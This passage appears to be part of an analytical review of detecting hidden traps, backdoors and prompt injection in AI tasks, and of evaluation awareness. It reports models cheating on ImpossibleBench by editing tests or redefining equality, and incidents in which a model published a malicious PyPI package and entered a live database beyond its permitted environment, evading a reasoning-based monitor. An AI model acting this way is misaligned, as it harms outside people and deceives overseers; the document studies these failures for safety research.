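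The known constructions are also hard for an attacker to use. Obfuscation is too slow, and most of the hidden backdoors require control over how the model is trained, which someone who can only send text to a chatbot doesn't have. The signature backdoor is more practical because signature schemes are standard software, but it is hidden only from buyers who can't read the model's code.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that undetectable traps are rare, since they wouldn't appear among known cases anyway. A better argument is that few attackers will pay for anything more elaborate than fake accounts while those still work, though that could change if detectors get good at catching simple tricks.

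### Whether natural tasks have a fixed source

AI agents read emails, web pages and documents for their users, and as Gluch and colleagues note, instructions embedded in such material can redirect an agent from its task. For example, an email might ask the agent to send a contract to Dana by Friday. This is ordinary work if the user's manager wrote the email, but an attack if a stranger wrote it to get hold of the contract. The wording may be identical in both cases, so no amount of computation on the text alone would distinguish them, but a verified sender's address might do so at once.

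Natural tasks also change over time. A detector tuned on last year's coding requests may flag this year's as suspicious because they involve new programming tools. The hardness theorems compare the constructor's source with a fixed natural source, so they don't cover this case, and neither detection nor concealment is guaranteed. To hide perfectly, the constructor would have to imitate a source that nobody can fully describe, so it is liable to leave traces.

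### Whether the detector is weaker than the attacker

The theorems about prompt filters and quadratic gaps in computing power apply when the defender has less computation than the attacker. A company that runs a large model usually has far more than the person typing into it, and puts a small filter in front of the model mainly to save money. It can use more computation on inputs that look odd. It also knows things that the attacker doesn't control, such as an account's history and what other users are sending. The defender is more likely to have less computation when a small model monitors a larger one. If a trap is built on public-key encryption, though, a realistic advantage in computing power won't help the defender.

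A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is an optimistic estimate of how a filter will do against people who adapt, as with the image detectors that Tramèr examined. Suppose a filter for injected instructions catches 95 percent of a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker tries new wordings, each with an independent 5 percent chance of getting through. The attacker has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts and a 90 percent chance within 45. An attacker who learns from the failures will need fewer attempts.

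### Whether one miss is enough

The attacker can make those 45 attempts only if failing has no consequences. If the operator suspends an account at the first flag, the attacker's chance of success with that account never rises above 5 percent. Long attacks also give the defender several chances to detect them. If the defender has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each step of a five-step attack, the whole attack goes unnoticed only about 3 percent of the time.

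Missing a single attack can be serious when the harm is immediate and permanent, as when an agent leaks a secret key, or when a thousand banks use a model with the same backdoor. In such cases, limiting what the system is allowed to do is likely to help more than slightly improving the detector.

### When traps are rare

When traps are rare, a detector can produce mostly false alarms even if no attacker has studied it. Suppose one task in 10,000 is a trap, and a detector catches 95 percent of traps but also flags 1 percent of natural tasks. Its advantage is high, at 0.94. But in a million tasks, it flags 95 of the 100 traps and 9,999 of the 999,900 natural tasks, so only about one flag in 106 is correct. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, finding one trap takes about nine hours on average.

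The same detector does much better where traps are common:

| Tasks that are traps | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% |

A developer who tests the detector on a set of tasks that is half adversarial will see almost no false alarms. In deployment, adversarial tasks may be much rarer, so almost all the alarms users see may be false.

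If one task in 10,000 is a trap, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the flags to be right. Checking flagged tasks with a second detector that has the same error rates would come close to this if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 flagged traps and 100 of the 9,999 flagged natural tasks. Two real detectors will probably wrongly flag some of the same unusual natural tasks, so the gain will be smaller.

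A flag still makes a trap about 94 times as likely as before, which is a good reason to run a slower and better test on the task, but not to accuse anyone. Only 5 of the 989,906 unflagged tasks are traps, or about one in 198,000.

### Testing a model from outside

Rare events also limit what a buyer can learn by testing a model before using it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that behave differently when an input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs meet it, but at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs in real use do. On all other inputs the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The trigger needn't be malicious. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested in hardly any snow, but its buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

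If the tester runs $m$ random test inputs, the chance that none of them meets the condition is about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the trigger even once. Srivastava proved that for any method of estimating the harm in real use, the average error on either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m ,$$

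where $L$ is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. Suppose the trigger occurs in half of real use and always causes harm, which otherwise never happens. The true harm rate is then either 0 or 0.5, and after 100 tests the average error is still at least 0.11.

Srivastava shows that choosing each test input based on earlier answers doesn't help if the triggers are scattered so randomly that every new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one. The guaranteed error is then only $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, because triggers scattered like this are also rare in real use. The result is correct, but with $\varepsilon=0.001$, $L=1$ and 125 tests, the guaranteed error is about 0.0002, which is not very alarming.

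A dangerous trigger has to occur often in deployment, but a tester who can choose any input must be unable to produce it. Srivastava constructs such a trigger from a trapdoor one-way function. Whoever controls the deployed system uses the trapdoor to turn every input into a trigger, while an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of producing one.

The theorem assumes that the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction, since anyone who can would also be able to make triggers. This strong assumption makes the cryptography unnecessary, because a secret 128-bit password attached to every real input would escape such a tester just as well. The signature backdoor, by contrast, stays hidden even from a tester who knows the public key.

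All of these bounds concern worst-case models, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. They also assume that the tester sees only outputs and has no inputs from real use. With real inputs, the problem can become easy. If half of them are triggers, a sample of ten includes at least one with 99.9 percent probability. Monitoring after release can quickly catch what thousands of earlier tests missed, provided that someone can recognise the harm and the first few cases aren't disastrous. When the likely trigger is already known, as with the car and snow, it's even simpler to test for it directly.

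### Coding tasks with no honest solution

A model's failure to spot a trap supports the hardness theorems only if no efficient detector with the same information could have spotted it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested models on traps that were visible to them. A language model altered tasks from two programming benchmarks so that the tests that check the finished code contradicted the written description, and a model could pass only by cheating. Either one test expects a wrong value, or two tests require different results from the same code. The prompts told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

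GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of large software repair tasks when the tests contained one wrong value, and on 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true. Such code suggests that the model had already noticed that an honest solution would fail.

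When Zhong and colleagues let the models hand a faulty task over to a human, GPT-5's cheating on the software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On the contradictory puzzles, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. Rewording the request would not reveal a computationally hidden flaw, so these failures concern how a model responds to a trap it has noticed or could easily notice. Training can change that response. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

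Language models that read the attempts afterwards detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software projects.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, says a model cheats when it goes against the intent of the evaluation's designer, even if it breaks no explicit rule. In one of NIST's examples, the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

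A reviewer often can't infer the designer's intent from the attempt alone. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its evaluations. They flagged legitimate solutions to hacking exercises, where designers hide the answers in many different ways, and became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms. An earlier prompt had forbidden models to look up more details of a software flaw. Even with more computing power, the reviewers could not have worked out that CAISI thought it reasonable for models to download and inspect the program's source code.

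Some questions with false or missing premises are easier to recognise than others. If a question gives a train's speed but not the distance, a solver can see that it has no answer by listing what the calculation needs. A request for an assignment that satisfies a formula assumes that one exists. If Feige's conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably refute that assumption for some kinds of random formula, even though it is false. Training could teach a model to check for the missing distance, and to stop after a reasonable effort on the formula and say that it doesn't know.

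### Recognising a test

Evaluators usually don't want a model to recognise that it is being tested, since it may then behave differently. In this case, the model has to detect that an evaluator constructed the task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify the tests among 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's result is how often it gave a random test a higher score than a random real session, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 percent. The results ranged from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

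These scores are well above chance but modest for a detector. If the ratings a model gave to tests and to real sessions followed bell curves of equal width, a model scoring 89 percent would catch only about 28 percent of tests while wrongly flagging 1 percent of real sessions.

The results also depend on which real sessions the researchers choose. When six models judged one another's transcripts of real use, which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in scores. All six rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model that seems to recognise tests may therefore be partly recognising which model wrote the transcript, and a different mix of writers can change which judge ranks first. Li and colleagues had the judging model regenerate up to the last nine messages of each session, but the differences between writers remained. They recommend drawing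 the real sessions from the judge's own model family.

Li and colleagues asked models about each transcript directly, so their results don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, while the models mention being tested much less often. A model may therefore have this information without mentioning it, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses it.

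No hardness theorem rules out models detecting these tests, because nobody built them to be computationally indistinguishable from real use. Evaluators may make them more realistic, but models are also getting better at recognising them.

### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

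Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence for only about 1 percent of its actions. For 72 percent, it reasoned that the results were part of the simulation, and for 27 percent its reasoning did not address whether the system was real.

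The model had some reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions described one, but evidence against that could accumulate. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation and each result is twice as likely to come from a real system, ten independent results make the odds about even. The results would not count as independent if the simulation might be a replica of the whole internet, a theory that another model in the incidents adopted for a while. A perfect replica would account for every result, so no test could rule it out, and the model would have to decide how to act without knowing whether the system was real.

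Mythos 5 behaved badly when it was unsure whether its target was real. Anthropic replayed the point just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent, roughly the same rate as before. Stating explicitly that the target was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

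A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. A hardness theorem can't explain the difference, because the reminder was equally easy to understand in both positions.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI found a similar gap between judgement and behaviour when they replayed the July incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When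 the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file isn't evidence either way.

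In nine of 43 runs of the original AISI exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent or less for the other six, including 1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

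The low rates may not mean that the newer Claude models are safer, because they were much more likely to suspect that the scenarios were testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also difficult to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the limits of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

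Training seems to affect this weakness. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

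One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's biased reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that relies on the model's own reasoning can fail even without any cryptography, and the obvious remedy is to check that reasoning against the system's logs.

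### Guessing who wrote a question

People can struggle to identify a problem's origin too. For *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected undergraduate game-theory questions from university instructors and had GPT-5 write others. In one version of the prompt, they warned GPT-5 that an expert would try to tell its questions from human ones. Another model rewrote all the questions in a uniform style, so that wording would not reveal their source. The judges were 67 students who had taken game theory, 35 of them in economics PhD programmes. Each classified 40 questions and earned 50 cents for every correct answer.

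On average, the participants were right 50.9 percent of the time, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They labeled 45.0 percent of the machine-written questions as machine-written, but also 43.1 percent of the human-written ones, an advantage of about 0.02. The PhD students did no better than the undergraduates.

Pooling all 2,680 judgements gave some sign of a difference. When Golub and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the true labels, the judges scored as well as they actually had in only 1.4 percent of shuffles. This evidence is fairly thin because none of the three groups of judges showed a significant difference on its own. The shuffled labels also produced an average score of 48.8 percent instead of 50, which makes the real score look more impressive. The signal was stronger among students who saw worked solutions and were at least moderately confident,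 but they were still right only 53.4 percent of the time.

A simple statistical classifier did much better, identifying the source of new questions with 67 to 70 percent accuracy from nine measurements, such as word counts and the number of equations. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the question. Solutions to human questions averaged 2.27 times the length of the question, compared with 1.66 or 1.96 times for GPT-5's questions, depending on the prompt. The same model wrote all the solutions, so the difference came from the questions.

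The students' failure is not evidence of computational hardness, because a test that needs little computation outperformed them. But GPT-5 had no access to that test. Golub and colleagues expect that prompting the model differently and filtering its output would easily remove these clues, and they suspect that the weaker human signal would survive such changes better.
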